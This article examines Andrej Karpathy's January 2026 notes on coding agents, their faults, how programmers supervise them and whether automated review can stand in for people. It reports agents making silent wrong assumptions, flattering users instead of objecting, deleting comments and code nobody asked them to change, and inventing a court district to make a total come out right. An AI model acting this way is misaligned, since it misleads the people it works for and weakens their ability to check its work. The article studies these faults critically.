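# The weaknesses of coding agents in Andrej Karpathy's January 2026 notes

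## The January 2026 notes and how coding agents work

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do programming work. It reads and changes the files of a software project, runs the code, and continues working based on the results. In early 2026 the two best-known agents were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. On 26 January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted notes on the social network X about several weeks of programming with Claude Code. He wrote that in those weeks agents had gone from doing a small part of his programming to doing most of it, and he described the mistakes they still made.

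Karpathy has a doctorate from Stanford and co-founded OpenAI. He directed artificial intelligence and Autopilot vision at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, returned to OpenAI for a year, and started his own company, Eureka Labs, in 2024. Many programmers know him from his video tutorials, and more know the phrase "vibe coding", which he coined in February 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) uses that phrase only for code that a model writes and nobody reviews. Karpathy's January notes describe a more careful practice, in which he still reads what the agent produces. A Hacker News thread on the notes, bigwheels's *A few random notes from Claude coding quite a bit* (2026), began the day they were published and drew 847 comments, some admiring and some hostile.

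### From request to finished change

A language model by itself only produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program. A coding agent therefore combines the model with ordinary software, called a harness, that carries out the actions specified in the model's text.

Three days before Karpathy's post, the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) explained in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* how the model and the harness work together in Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools (one of which runs commands on the computer), the permissions in force, the name of the working folder and, last, the programmer's request. The model receives the prompt and returns either a message for the programmer or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in the folder. If it returns a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the output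 to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool request.

Anthropic's *Agent loop* follows one small job through Claude Code's loop. A programmer types a request to fix the failing tests in a file that handles logins. (Tests are short programs that check whether other code behaves as it should.) On the first pass, the model requests a test run, and three tests fail. On the second, it requests the contents of the login file and the test file. On the third, it edits the login code and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth, it returns one sentence reporting the fix, and the loop ends.

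It ends there because the model's last output was plain text. Nothing else in the loop determines whether the work is done, so much depends on what the agent can check its work against. Passing tests are solid evidence about whatever the tests cover. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives an example with a looser standard, in which a user requests a "like" button. The agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands back something that should work, and the user then tries it out. An agent can also end by asking what the user meant, as Bolin points out, but nothing in the loop requires it to.

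The harness sends the whole history back to the model on every pass, so the prompt grows with each file and each command. Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can take into account at one time, including its own reply. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls and fill the window. The harness then replaces the history with a summary, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may disappear. A new session starts with nothing from the earlier conversation in its window.

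Programmers work around this forgetting with a context file, a text file of standing instructions that the agent reads at the start of its work. Claude Code uses one called CLAUDE.md; other agents use AGENTS.md. A team might use the file to record its naming conventions or the commands that run its tests. Claude Code includes the contents of CLAUDE.md in every request to the model, so they remain intact when the harness summarises the rest.

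The programmer can also decide how much the agent may do without asking. In one setting, Claude Code asks for approval before every edit and every command. In plan mode, it explores the project and proposes a plan, but does not edit the source files until the programmer approves it.

Someone then has to look at the result, usually in an IDE (integrated development environment), the editor where a programmer reads, changes and runs code. In January, Karpathy kept a few Claude Code sessions in windows on the left of his screen and an IDE on the right, where he viewed the code and edited it by hand. On a shared project, the change then normally becomes a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues review before it joins the main code.

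### The 80% claim

Karpathy wrote that his work had been "about 80% manual+autocomplete coding and 20% agents" in November 2025, and "80% agent coding and 20% edits+touchups" by December. Autocomplete is grouped with manual coding because the programmer still chooses where each piece of code goes. He moves the cursor there and types the first few letters, then accepts the model's suggestion for the rest with a keystroke. With an agent, he describes the change in English and the model chooses where the code goes. Karpathy called this "easily the biggest change" to his way of coding in about two decades, a remark reprinted with long passages of the notes in *Claude Code #4*, a newsletter post from early February 2026.

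These percentages are Karpathy's estimates of his own work, not measurements. He did not say whether they refer to lines of code, hours or tasks, and the figures might differ a lot depending on which he meant, since a difficult fifth of the code can easily take more than a fifth of the time. The 80% figure also does not measure productivity. Karpathy said in the same notes that it was unclear how to measure any speedup, and that the main effect for him was a wider range of work, both small programs that would not have been worth the trouble before and code in areas he had not known well enough to attempt.

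The AI Corner's *Andrej Karpathy*, a newsletter summary of a later interview, gives the figure more loosely. It quotes him describing a move from "80-20" to "like 20-80" and reports him saying that he had not typed a line of code since December. That is hard to reconcile with his doing a fifth of the work in December as edits and touch-ups, unless he dictated those too. The numbers support little more than a shift from coding mostly by hand to coding mostly by agent.

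It is also uncertain how far his experience applies to other people. He guessed that something similar was happening to a share of engineers "well into double digit percent". One commenter in the Hacker News thread complained that Karpathy had never made clear which project his conclusions came from. The complaint is fair, because agents are much better suited to some kinds of software than others. In *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, Addy Osmani thought the reversal might apply more to new or personal projects than to established applications, where a change has to fit a large body of older code.

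Karpathy attributed the shift to better models, and the timing supports him. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, treats its combination with Claude Code as a key moment for AI programming. Karpathy said both Claude and Codex crossed the threshold in December. However, a change in his projects could also have shifted the percentages, and he published nothing that separates the two causes.

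### What he had said in October

Three months earlier, Karpathy had seemed to hold the opposite view. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he spoke of a "decade of agents" when others in the industry were talking about a year. Karpathy answered that an agent should be thought of as something like an employee or an intern. He said nobody was giving Claude or Codex an intern's work because "they just don't work". They were not intelligent enough, could not operate a computer properly, and did not learn on the job, so they would not retain an instruction given once. He expected fixing these problems to take about ten years, but admitted that this estimate came from intuition.

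The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* compared this remark with the January notes and called the change a complete reversal. That is only partly right, because a minute before the remark, in the same interview, Karpathy had called the early agents extremely impressive and said he used them daily. Willison noticed in October that he and Karpathy were using the word "agent" differently. He agreed with Karpathy that agents able to replace a human worker and keep learning were not coming in 2025, but he thought coding agents that run tools in a loop had already arrived. The January notes don't describe an agent that can work unsupervised as an employee would, so they don't contradict Karpathy's earlier remark.

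Karpathy did change his mind about code. In mid-October he had released nanochat, a small but complete kit for building a chatbot like ChatGPT. It had about 8,000 lines of code, mostly in Python, and anyone could train a modest model with it on rented hardware for around $100. According to Gizmodo's *Even the Inventor of Vibe Coding Says Vibe Coding Can't Cut It*, he had written nearly all of it by hand with autocomplete. He had tried the Claude and Codex agents a few times and found them "net unhelpful".

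He gave Patel the reasons, and the best is a technical example. Nanochat trains its model on eight processors at once. Each processor works out corrections to the model from its own share of the data, and the eight then have to pool them. Most programmers use a standard component for the pooling. Karpathy didn't need it, because he had written his own routine inside the step that applies the corrections. The agents kept trying to put the standard component back. They also wrapped his code in safeguards suited to a commercial product, when he was content to rely on a few assumptions, and they used outdated functions. He could clean all this up, but then the agents saved him no work. Describing what he wanted in English also took more typing than going to the right spot in the code and letting autocomplete finish the line.

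Karpathy thought the models had absorbed too many conventional ways of writing code from the internet, and nanochat was unconventional. This was one user's judgement of one unusual project, with no experiment behind it, but it fits the two places where agents did help him. One was a routine report, made up of the sort of code that exists online in thousands of copies. The other was the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units a model works with, and which he was rewriting in Rust for speed. He knew little Rust, but there is plenty of Rust code for a model to learn from, and he had a Python version that he understood completely, along with tests to compare the two. In October he told Patel that autocomplete was his "sweet spot" and that he sometimes used an agent for some types of code. That is roughly consistent with the 20% he later gave for November.

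### "Asterisks" in February

By late February 2026, Karpathy was placing the turning point in December. "Coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since", he wrote in a post that Willison quoted on 26 February, adding that there were "a number of asterisks". He credited the newer models with better work, more persistence and an ability to stay coherent through long tasks. The first half of his sentence is too strong if taken literally, because he had been using agents every day in October.

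His example was a job on a remote machine. According to *Programming is Becoming Unrecognizable* (2026), a post on the commentary blog gu-log that reproduces the instruction, Karpathy told an agent to log in, install a model that analyses video, test its performance, build a simple web page for it, set it up as a permanent service and write a report. The agent worked for about half an hour. It ran into several problems, looked up solutions online and fixed them without Karpathy's help. By this account, the same job would have taken a weekend three months earlier.

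One limit was open-ended work. Earlier in February, according to gu-log's *Karpathy's Honest Take* (2026), agents still made no progress when Karpathy asked them to improve nanochat, though he found them "still incredibly net useful" on well-defined tasks under his supervision. That limit had begun to ease by mid-March, when Willison described autoresearch, Karpathy's new system in which a coding agent runs hundreds of semi-autonomous experiments on ways to train nanochat. Drawing on another programmer's use of the same method, Willison explained that a script that scores each attempt lets an agent act on a vague goal such as "make it faster".

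Karpathy's January notes were strongly favourable overall. After going through the agents' faults, he called the change "a net huge improvement" and said he could hardly imagine returning to manual coding. He enjoyed programming more with much of the drudgery gone, and he admired the way an agent would keep working on a problem long after a person would have left it for another day. He did not yet work for Anthropic, whose product he was praising and criticising. He joined the company on 19 May 2026, almost four months after the notes, to work on the large training runs behind its Claude models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

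## The faults Karpathy listed and the supervision he advised

Nearly all of Karpathy's criticism of coding agents is in one paragraph of the January notes, which the first comment in bigwheels's Hacker News thread reproduces. He wrote that the agents' mistakes had changed from simple syntax errors to "subtle conceptual errors that a slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev might do". He then listed about ten specific faults, which fall roughly into three groups: things the agent fails to tell the programmer, code more elaborate than the task needs, and changes that nobody requested. He gave no counts, and the only fault he ranked was wrong assumptions, which he called the most common.

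A hypothetical bicycle repair shop has a web page where staff look up repair jobs. The page lists fifty jobs at a time, each with the customer's name and phone number and the price. A programmer tells a coding agent, "Add a button that exports the repairs list to a file." The request looks complete, and the agent could carry it out in a few minutes.

### Faults of communication

According to Karpathy, the most common fault is that models make "wrong assumptions on your behalf and just run along with them without ...". In the repair shop, "the repairs list" could mean the fifty jobs on the screen or every job in the database. The agent chooses the fifty because the page's code already has them. It writes the export and a test with ten jobs, and the test passes. Months later, the shop's accountant receives a file with fifty jobs instead of nine hundred. Exporting fifty might have been the right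 choice, but the agent was at fault for not mentioning that it had made a choice, because the programmer then had no reason to check.

Karpathy also wrote that the models "don't manage their confusion" and "don't seek clarifications". Suppose the code stores two prices for each job and nothing explains which one the customer paid. A careful programmer would realise that she did not know and read further or ask. The agent picks one, and its closing message sounds as confident as if there had been only one price. The user could have answered a question in a few seconds, but nothing in the agent's loop requires it to ask.

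The agents "don't surface inconsistencies" either. The shop's context file might prohibit exporting phone numbers, while the list the programmer wants exported contains them. The agent follows one instruction without reporting the conflict. Agents also don't "present tradeoffs". Building the file in the browser takes a dozen lines of code but gets slow with long lists. The server can handle long lists, but building the file there gives the data a new way out of the system, which needs its own permission check. The better choice depends on how many repairs the shop does and who may see them. The agent makes that choice without this information, which the programmer has.

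Karpathy's other two complaints about communication concern disagreement. He wrote that models "don't push back when they should" and are "still a little too sycophantic". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user when it should object. If the programmer wants the file at a public web address so that staff don't have to log in, a colleague would point out that this publishes the customers' phone numbers. An agent that doesn't push back just creates the address. If the programmer then complains, mistakenly, that the dates in the file are in the wrong order, a sycophantic agent apologises and reverses them. The words "still" and "a little" suggest that Karpathy had seen more sycophantic models before.

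Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, gives a real example of a silent assumption from MenuGen, his app that makes pictures of the dishes on a restaurant menu. Customers logged in with a Google account and bought credits through Stripe, a payment service. The agent identified who had paid by matching the email address on the Stripe payment with the one on the Google account, so a customer who used different addresses could pay and receive nothing. Karpathy's remedy was to give each user a permanent ID and attach the payment to that. MenuGen dates from 2025, so the error probably came from an older model than those he used in January, but in April 2026 he presented it as a kind of mistake that agents still made.

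### Faults of design and scope

Karpathy complained that the models "overcomplicate code and APIs" and "bloat abstractions". An API is the set of functions and options through which one piece of software uses another. An abstraction is general code that lets a program treat several things alike, which is useful when there are several. The repair shop needs only one kind of file, but the agent might write a system for exporting any data in any format, with a list of formats that contains one entry and an export function with eight unnecessary options out of nine. The button would work, but every later change to it would take longer because someone would have to understand the system first.

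The models also "don't clean up dead code after themselves". Dead code is code that the program no longer uses. For example, if an agent tries a spreadsheet library, fails and switches to plain text, the library and its supporting functions may stay in the project. They do no harm when the program runs, but the next person to read the code has to work out whether they matter.

The remaining fault is that models make edits nobody requested. Karpathy wrote that they sometimes "change/remove comments and code they don't like or don't sufficiently understand", even when these have nothing to do with the task. For example, the file that contains the repairs page might also contain a two-second pause, with a comment explaining that the card reader crashes without it. If the agent deletes both as clutter while adding the export button, every test of the export passes, but the card reader starts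 crashing. A deleted comment is particularly easy to miss because comments don't affect how a program runs, so ordinary tests don't fail when one is missing. Karpathy had tried to fix all these faults with a few simple instructions in CLAUDE.md, but they continued.

### Why conceptual errors are hard to spot

A syntax error, such as a missing bracket, breaks the grammar of the programming language. The program will not run, and the computer usually reports the line at fault. When an agent makes such an error, the harness sends the report back to the model, which can correct the line before the programmer sees it. This loop removes many easy mistakes, so the programmer mostly sees those that produced no error message. That may explain part of the change Karpathy noticed, alongside the better models.

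In a conceptual error, valid code rests on a mistaken idea of what the code has to do. MenuGen's email matching would have passed any test in which the developer used one address for both accounts. To see the problem, a reviewer has to know that people often have more than one email address, which is not stated in the code.

The blog Midwest Frontier AI describes similar errors in a map of the US federal court districts, built with Claude Code. When the count of districts came out too low, Claude Opus 4.5 made up the shortfall by inventing a second district in South Carolina, which has only one. Claude also removed Yellowstone National Park, a few military bases and a prison from the map instead of moving them from one district to another. Anyone who looked at the map would see the hole at Yellowstone, but someone who checked only the total would miss the invented district.

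Karpathy's comparison with a hasty junior developer fits these errors well. Junior developers may know the programming language but not the business, and when rushed they guess instead of asking. The comparison is less useful as a guide to supervision. A junior who hears once why payments need a permanent user ID will probably remember it, while an agent starts its next session with no memory of the correction unless someone has put it in the context file. A person's abilities also tend to be more consistent than an agent's. At Sequoia, Karpathy compared agents to interns, but he also said that the best models could restructure a 100,000-line code base and yet might tell him to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. An agent's good work on a hard task is therefore weaker evidence of how it will do on the next task than a person's would be.

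### A thousand lines cut to a hundred

Karpathy illustrated the excess code with an exchange he had apparently had more than once. The model writes an "inefficient, bloated, brittle construction over 1000 lines", he asks "umm couldn't you just do this instead?", and the model replies "of course!" and immediately cuts the code to 100 lines.

The model could presumably have written the short version from the start. If so, the fault lies in its default behaviour and is easy to correct, provided that someone with enough experience to doubt the code reads it. The loop may encourage this default, because 1,000 lines that pass the tests finish the job as well as 100 do.

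The exchange doesn't show that the model could have found the simpler design alone, though. The word "this" in Karpathy's question refers to a design he had already thought of, and the model built it after he pointed it out. Asking the model only to shorten the code would be a better test. Its "of course!" is also weak evidence, because a sycophantic model would agree just as readily to a simplification that left out something essential. Karpathy published neither version of the code, so nobody else can check what the 900 lines that were removed did.

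Merely asking for simpler code failed in another project, MicroGPT, his attempt to fit the training and running of a small language model into a single, very simple Python file. He told the Sequoia audience that he had kept prompting a model to simplify the code further and that "it just couldn't". He thought the models had not practised this sort of work in training. The 1,000-line case probably describes more ordinary code, for which the models have seen many simple solutions, whereas they may be unable to simplify unusual code.

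### Sessions, reading and plans

Karpathy kept an IDE open beside a few Claude Code sessions, which makes sense as a response to these faults. A session window mainly shows the agent's description of its work. If that description leaves out an assumption or a deleted comment, the programmer has to find it by reading the code in the IDE. Karpathy therefore rejected the claim, popular at the time, that programmers no longer needed an IDE.

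He also doubted agent swarms, in which many agents work at once, often with one assigning tasks to the others. He wrote that the enthusiasm for both ideas was "too much for right now". He gave no separate reason for doubting swarms, but his next sentence was about mistakes, and more agents produce more code for the same person to check.

His doubts did not hold back the industry, or him, for long. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced agent swarms for Claude Code, and *Claude Code #4* predicted that the best engineers would pull further ahead as they learned to supervise the swarms. In a later interview, Karpathy said he felt nervous when he had not used up his subscription. The AI Corner took this as a reason to run more agents in parallel.

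Karpathy advised watching agents "like a hawk" on "any code you actually care about", so he did not demand the same care for throwaway programs. He thought he could still review code well, although his ability to write it by hand was fading. He did not say how closely to read. In the Hacker News thread, someone asked Willison whether he had verified each line of a program an agent had written for him. Willison replied that he had looked closely enough to rule out architectural mistakes and "nasty gotchas". Reading at that level would probably catch MenuGen's email matching but could easily miss a deleted comment.

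In March 2026 the programmer Edward Yang, blogging as ezyang (2026), gave junior colleagues nearly the opposite advice in *Read Less, Steer More*. They were reading far more code than before because of agents, and asked him how to get better at it. He answered that anyone who treats an agent's output as code to read has already lost, and that they should read less and direct the agent more. His approach helps prevent silent assumptions, because the agent has fewer choices to make once the programmer has settled the important ones. It helps less with unrequested edits, because a programmer can hardly forbid each one in advance.

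Plan mode most directly addresses the communication faults, and Karpathy found that things got better with it. In the repair shop example, a plan with the step "export the fifty jobs on the screen" would have let the programmer correct the assumption before the agent wrote any code. Karpathy also saw a need for "a lightweight inline plan mode". He didn't elaborate, but he seems to have meant that the agent would briefly state its intentions in the ordinary conversation when a task is too small for a separate planning stage.

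By April he wanted something more thorough than plan mode. He told the Sequoia audience that he did not "fully like" it as a concept, though it was useful, and that he would rather work out a detailed specification with the agent, perhaps as the program's documentation, and then have the agent fill in the details. A short plan may be enough for a small job, while a large one may call for a full specification, but both show only the assumptions that somebody writes into them. A plan with the line "add the credits to the customer's account after payment" would not have shown how MenuGen identified the customer.

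### Success criteria

The rest of Karpathy's advice was about getting agents to work longer without help. "Don't tell it what to do, give it success criteria and watch it go," he wrote. Success criteria are checkable conditions, such as tests that must pass, which the programmer sets instead of giving step-by-step orders. Programmers call such orders imperative and a description of the desired result declarative. Karpathy recommended the declarative style because models are very good at looping until they meet a specific goal.

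Programmers can apply this by having the agent write tests before it writes the code. For the repair shop, a good test would put 120 jobs in the database, run the export and require 120 rows in the file. But if the agent writes the test alone, it may assume that only the fifty jobs on the screen belong in the export, and then the test and the code will share the mistake. Programmers can guard against this by reading the tests closely, even when they only skim the rest of the code. Tests are often short, and they show concretely what the agent took the request to mean. Karpathy also suggested connecting the agent to a web browser so that it can press the button and look at the result.

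*Karpathy on Claude Code*, a detailed summary of the notes, describes a further technique in which the agent first writes a naive algorithm that is very likely to be correct, and the programmer then asks it to make the algorithm faster while preserving correctness. Suppose the repair shop wants to find duplicates among 10,000 customer records. The naive method compares every record with every other, which takes 10,000 × 9,999 / 2, or about 50 million comparisons, but a person can check the code at a glance. A faster method goes through the records once and keeps an index of those already processed. The agent can run both methods on thousands of small random lists and investigate any difference in the results.

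The programmer who blogs as softwaredoug (2022) gave the same advice before coding agents were in use, and recommended keeping the slow version in the system permanently. Karpathy's nanochat tokenizer had followed a similar pattern, with its Python version as the standard for the Rust one. Comparing the two versions can't reveal an error in the original idea. For example, if both treat two customers with the same name as one person, their results will match.

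Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, showed how much an agent can do with good criteria. He used a variant of autoresearch, Karpathy's system for automatic experiments, to speed up Liquid, Shopify's software for filling in web page templates. According to Willison, Liquid had 974 tests, and a script ran them and measured the speed after each change. About 120 experiments made Liquid 53% faster on the benchmark, although hundreds of people had worked on the code over 20 years. Willison thought the speedup would have been impossible without the tests.

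Other work is harder to measure. One commenter in bigwheels's thread thought it was nearly impossible to write true success criteria for a computer game in advance, because so much depends on how the game looks and feels.

### Letting an agent loop and watching it "like a hawk"

In his notes, Karpathy advises programmers to keep agents looping for longer and also to watch them like a hawk. It is hard to do both in practice, because reading every change as it arrives slows the agent to human reading speed, while a programmer who leaves it alone for half an hour may come back to a lot of unread code.

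The two pieces of advice fit together better if the criteria and the reading check different things. A test can establish that the export contains 120 rows without measuring whether the code took 100 lines or 1,000, or whether a comment disappeared. A programmer can let the agent loop until the tests pass, and then read the result before accepting it. The software engineer Dan Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, describes a similar arrangement at his company, where an automated process turns customers' support tickets into pull requests and a person reviews every fix. When he wrote it, he knew of no false positives.

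Limiting what the agent may change also reduces the need to watch it. Fortune (2026) describes the method behind autoresearch, which another writer named the "Karpathy Loop". The agent may edit one file, has one measure to improve and gets a fixed time for each experiment. Karpathy also told it what not to change and when to stop and report. An agent limited to one file cannot delete comments in others, but it can still clutter the file it edits.

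Karpathy later put more emphasis on letting agents work with less supervision. *Karpathy: Agents End Human-in-Loop Coding and Research*, a summary of his interview with the investor Sarah Guo, quotes him saying "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck". He was discussing autoresearch, which had found better settings for training a small language model than he had with two decades of experience. There, a single number shows whether each attempt has improved the model, but few programming tasks have such a clear measure. In the same interview, he still tied the amount of review to how much the programmer cared about the code, much as he had in January.

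In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy*, from September 2026, Horthy argued that agents working alone still made codebases unmaintainable, despite better models. His company, HumanLayer, had tried the approach and failed.

### Later remarks on code quality

Karpathy gave the Sequoia talk on 20 April 2026, according to Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), almost three months after the notes. Anthropic's models had gone from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, which he mentioned in the talk, but his complaints about design had hardly changed. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes him as saying that looking at the agents' code sometimes gave him "a little bit of a heart attack". He called the code "very bloaty", with a lot of copying and pasting and "awkward abstractions that are brittle", and said that it worked, "but it's just really gross". He suspected that training gave the models little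 or no reward for elegant code, and he saw no fundamental obstacle to improvement.

In the same talk, he described December in a way that is hard to reconcile with his January list. He said that the new models' code came out fine and that he couldn't remember the last time he had corrected it. He trusted the system more and more, he said, "And then I was vibe coding." Dubach includes that sentence, but it is missing from the AI-tidied transcript on Karpathy's own blog. Yet in the January notes, which cover much the same period, he describes sending back constructions of 1,000 lines. He may have been thinking of different projects, since he spent much of December on side projects and might not have cared enough about their code to watch it. Or he may have remembered the month as smoother than it was. His recollection is poor evidence of how often the agents went wrong.

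His later remarks were more about what agents could produce than about their code. In January he had expected 2026 to bring a flood of low-quality material, which he called a "slopacolypse". In June, three weeks after joining Anthropic, he wrote of the company's new Claude Fable 5 that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap". The passage, which Willison quotes, is about his growing appetite for software, including single-use apps, and does not mention code quality.

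An agent in a loop can correct only what it can observe. Karpathy later had Claude Opus 5 build an animated world and called the result rough but fun. The Decoder reported that the model made errors because it could not watch its own video and had to rely on screenshots.

In late November, International Business Times UK's *AI Superstar Andrej Karpathy Lets Claude Write 45,000 Lines of Code* (2026) reported Karpathy's account of a much larger project, in which Claude Opus 5.5 built him an interactive map of the United States from 31 public data sources in seven hours. Its 45,000 lines are more than five times the length of nanochat and were written at over 100 lines a minute. Some areas were missing from the map, which anyone can see on the screen. But a wrong assumption about how to combine two of the sources could go unnoticed in the code, and nobody can read 100 lines a minute as closely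 as Karpathy advised.

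## The view that better models and automated review will remove the faults

If agents write code faster than anyone can read it, other agents could review it while developers wait for models that make fewer mistakes. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and heads its team at Anthropic, took this view in his reply to Karpathy's notes, though he accepted that the faults existed. According to Osmani, he expected future models to write "less sloppy code" and to get better at repairing existing code. Until then, he recommended having the model review its own work in a fresh context window, which contains nothing from the session in which it wrote the code.

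Cherny framed this as a bet against the "slopacolypse", the flood of low-quality material that Karpathy expected in 2026. Karpathy thought it would reach GitHub, where programmers share code, as well as social networks, research papers and digital media generally. Cherny's reasons for doubting it apply only to code, because a model that writes cleaner programs doesn't stop people from publishing bad articles. Neither forecast came with a measure, so it is hard to say which is proving right. In May, Mims (2026) reported in *The AI Superstars Who Say a 'Vibe Slop' Crisis Is Coming* that two engineers who had built the core of OpenClaw, a very popular AI agent, warned that AI was already flooding the world with bad and possibly dangerous code. Their warning supports Karpathy's forecast, but it is only the impression of two well-placed people.

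### Why waiting might work

The best argument for Cherny's view is how fast the models have improved. In a podcast interview in February 2026, he recalled that Claude Code had written perhaps 10% of his code when it came out a year earlier. His colleague Cat Wu remembered reading every permission request at that time and often refusing. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), she said that by July she could get many features from a single request. Agents had already stopped making most of the syntax errors that programmers once had to correct. If conceptual errors go the same way, much of the supervision Karpathy advised will prove temporary.

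Cherny's team plans its work expecting models to improve. He said in the February interview that extra software built around a model might improve its results by 10 or 20% in some area, but that the next model usually wiped out the gain. The team therefore always considers waiting a few months instead.

Cherny's bet also depends on repairing code after it is written. Excess code is a burden mainly because people have to read and maintain it for years. Cherny said that no part of Claude Code was more than about six months old, because the team kept rewriting it. A needless abstraction does limited harm if it lasts only that long. Thariq Shihipar, another member of the team, told Willison that he now favoured rewriting whole programs, which experienced engineers have traditionally advised against. He gave the example of Bun, the software that runs Claude Code. The team had rewritten Bun in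 a different programming language, and Anthropic apparently began shipping the new version to customers in June.

Even with the good set of tests that Shihipar made a condition, a rewrite can fix only the faults that something reveals. An agent can find dead code by searching for functions that nothing uses. It would have more trouble recognising MenuGen's email matching as a fault, because the matching looks like a deliberate choice, and a faithful rewrite would reproduce it. Shihipar said that a codebase may be the only copy of its specification, and in that case nothing else records which behaviours were mistakes.

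### Cherny's figures

Cherny offered his own work as evidence, writing that Claude had produced all his code for more than two months and that he did not "even make small edits by hand". He had shipped 27 pull requests one day and 22 the next. He put the share of "our code" written by Claude at "pretty much 100%". However, an Anthropic spokesperson gave Nolan (2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*) lower figures of 70% to 90% for the company and about 90% for Claude Code itself. By "our code", Cherny may have meant only his own team's, though Nolan took him to mean the whole company's. In a March interview with The Pragmatic Engineer, Cherny gave an average of about 80% for Anthropic.

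Cherny also sells the tool, and Nolan notes that people in the industry have reasons to exaggerate what their products can do. Unlike his customers, Cherny can change Claude Code when it fails him. In June, though, *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that he was still writing no code by hand after eight months.

The pull request counts measure volume. Over an eight-hour day, 27 pull requests is one every 18 minutes, which leaves little time for close reading, especially for someone also directing the agents. In February, Cherny said the two instructions in his personal context file were to post each pull request in a channel called "stamps", where a colleague could approve it, and to merge it automatically once a colleague did. The counts don't show how carefully those colleagues read the code or how many of the 49 changes later needed repair.

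### How a fresh review works

In the simplest version of automated review, a programmer opens a new session, gives the model the finished code and asks it to look for problems. Anthropic released a more elaborate version in March 2026 (*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*). When someone opens a pull request, several agents search it for bugs in parallel, then check their findings to remove false alarms and rank the rest by severity. The programmer receives a summary and comments on particular lines. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25, so reviewing 27 pull requests in a day would cost roughly $400 to $675.

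A model can find mistakes it has just made if it reviews the code without the record of its earlier reasoning. In the original session, it works from that record. If it starts by treating an email address as identifying a customer, all its later work depends on that choice. A reviewer that sees only the code has to work out what the code does, and might check what happens to a customer with two addresses. Cherny compared this to a coworker finding a bug that the code's author had missed, according to *Code Review & Test Time Compute* (2026), a summary of his posts.

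Yan (2026) gives two more reasons in *Multi-Agents*, based on experience at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. After hours of work, an agent's context window is full of files, commands and failed attempts, and models make poorer decisions as the context grows. A new reviewer starts with a short context. It also hasn't seen the user's instructions, so it is freer to question what the user asked for. The repair shop's agent was following instructions when it put customers' phone numbers at a public web address, but a reviewer that hadn't seen those instructions might report a leak.

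The missing instructions also limit what a reviewer can find. Code that exports fifty jobs is valid, and is wrong only because the programmer intended something else. Cognition deals with this by having the coding agent compare the reviewer's findings with the user's instructions and discard any findings that don't apply. This keeps the reviewer from undoing deliberate choices, but the agent that made the unstated assumption still decides which findings to keep.

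### What the reviews catch

Anthropic reported that 54% of its pull requests received substantive comments after it introduced its automated review system, up from 16%. Among changes of more than 1,000 lines, 84% produced findings, with an average of 7.5 each. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. In one case, the system stopped a one-line change that would have broken the login checks of a live service, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have noticed the problem. Cognition found an average of two bugs per Devin pull request and considered 58% of those bugs severe. Both companies sell these reviews, and neither company's figures include bugs that the reviews missed.

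The results of independent experiments are more mixed. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handled the same error when it appeared in their own output and when it came from outside. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they had the knowledge to fix. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4 was 41.4%. This supports the idea behind fresh reviews, but the main tests used mathematical reasoning, and the models are now old.

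Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested the method by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, a third of which were code, and having Claude Opus 4.6 review each piece under several conditions. He scored the reviews with F1, a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were right. A fresh session scored 28.6%, a single review in the original session 27.1%, and a second review in the original session 21.7%. The difference between the fresh session and the single review could easily be chance. Song first reported a clear advantage for the fresh session over the single review, but withdrew that conclusion after finding that he could not verify the records of one run and that the advantage came from another run.

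The fresh session also found only 27% of the planted errors. Song's scoring may be somewhat harsh, because it counted any finding that didn't match a planted error as false, even if the problem was real. Still, a reviewer that misses most of the errors in a short piece of work cannot replace a careful reader.

In July 2026, newer models did better on a different task. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming contest problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then had each model review and rewrite solutions without running them. GPT-5.5 improved its own score from 71.6% to 84.5%. Claude's score stayed at 91.4% because its review fixed three solutions and broke three others. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed three and broke thirteen.

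So review helps most when the first attempt leaves a lot to correct, and a weaker reviewer can make good code worse. Anthropic's system reduces that risk by commenting on the code instead of replacing it. Contest problems are also easier for agents than ordinary work because they state exactly what the program must do, while the faults Karpathy considered most common arise when the request leaves something out. Xiang and colleagues measured whether the programs were correct, not whether they contained excess code.

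### The Claude Code team in July

When Anthropic released its review system in March, it left approval of each pull request to a person. Four months later, Wu told Willison that Claude reviewed every change to Claude Code and was the only reviewer for a growing share of changes to the product's "outer layers". Code owners, the people responsible for particular parts of the code, still reviewed every critical change to the core by hand.

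Wu said it had taken more than six months to reach this point. At first people reviewed everything. The team then looked for groups of files where the automated reviewer was catching every problem, and stopped reviewing those by hand. When something went wrong in the live product, the team found the pull request responsible, improved the reviewer to catch that kind of bug, and added the case to a permanent set of tests for future versions.

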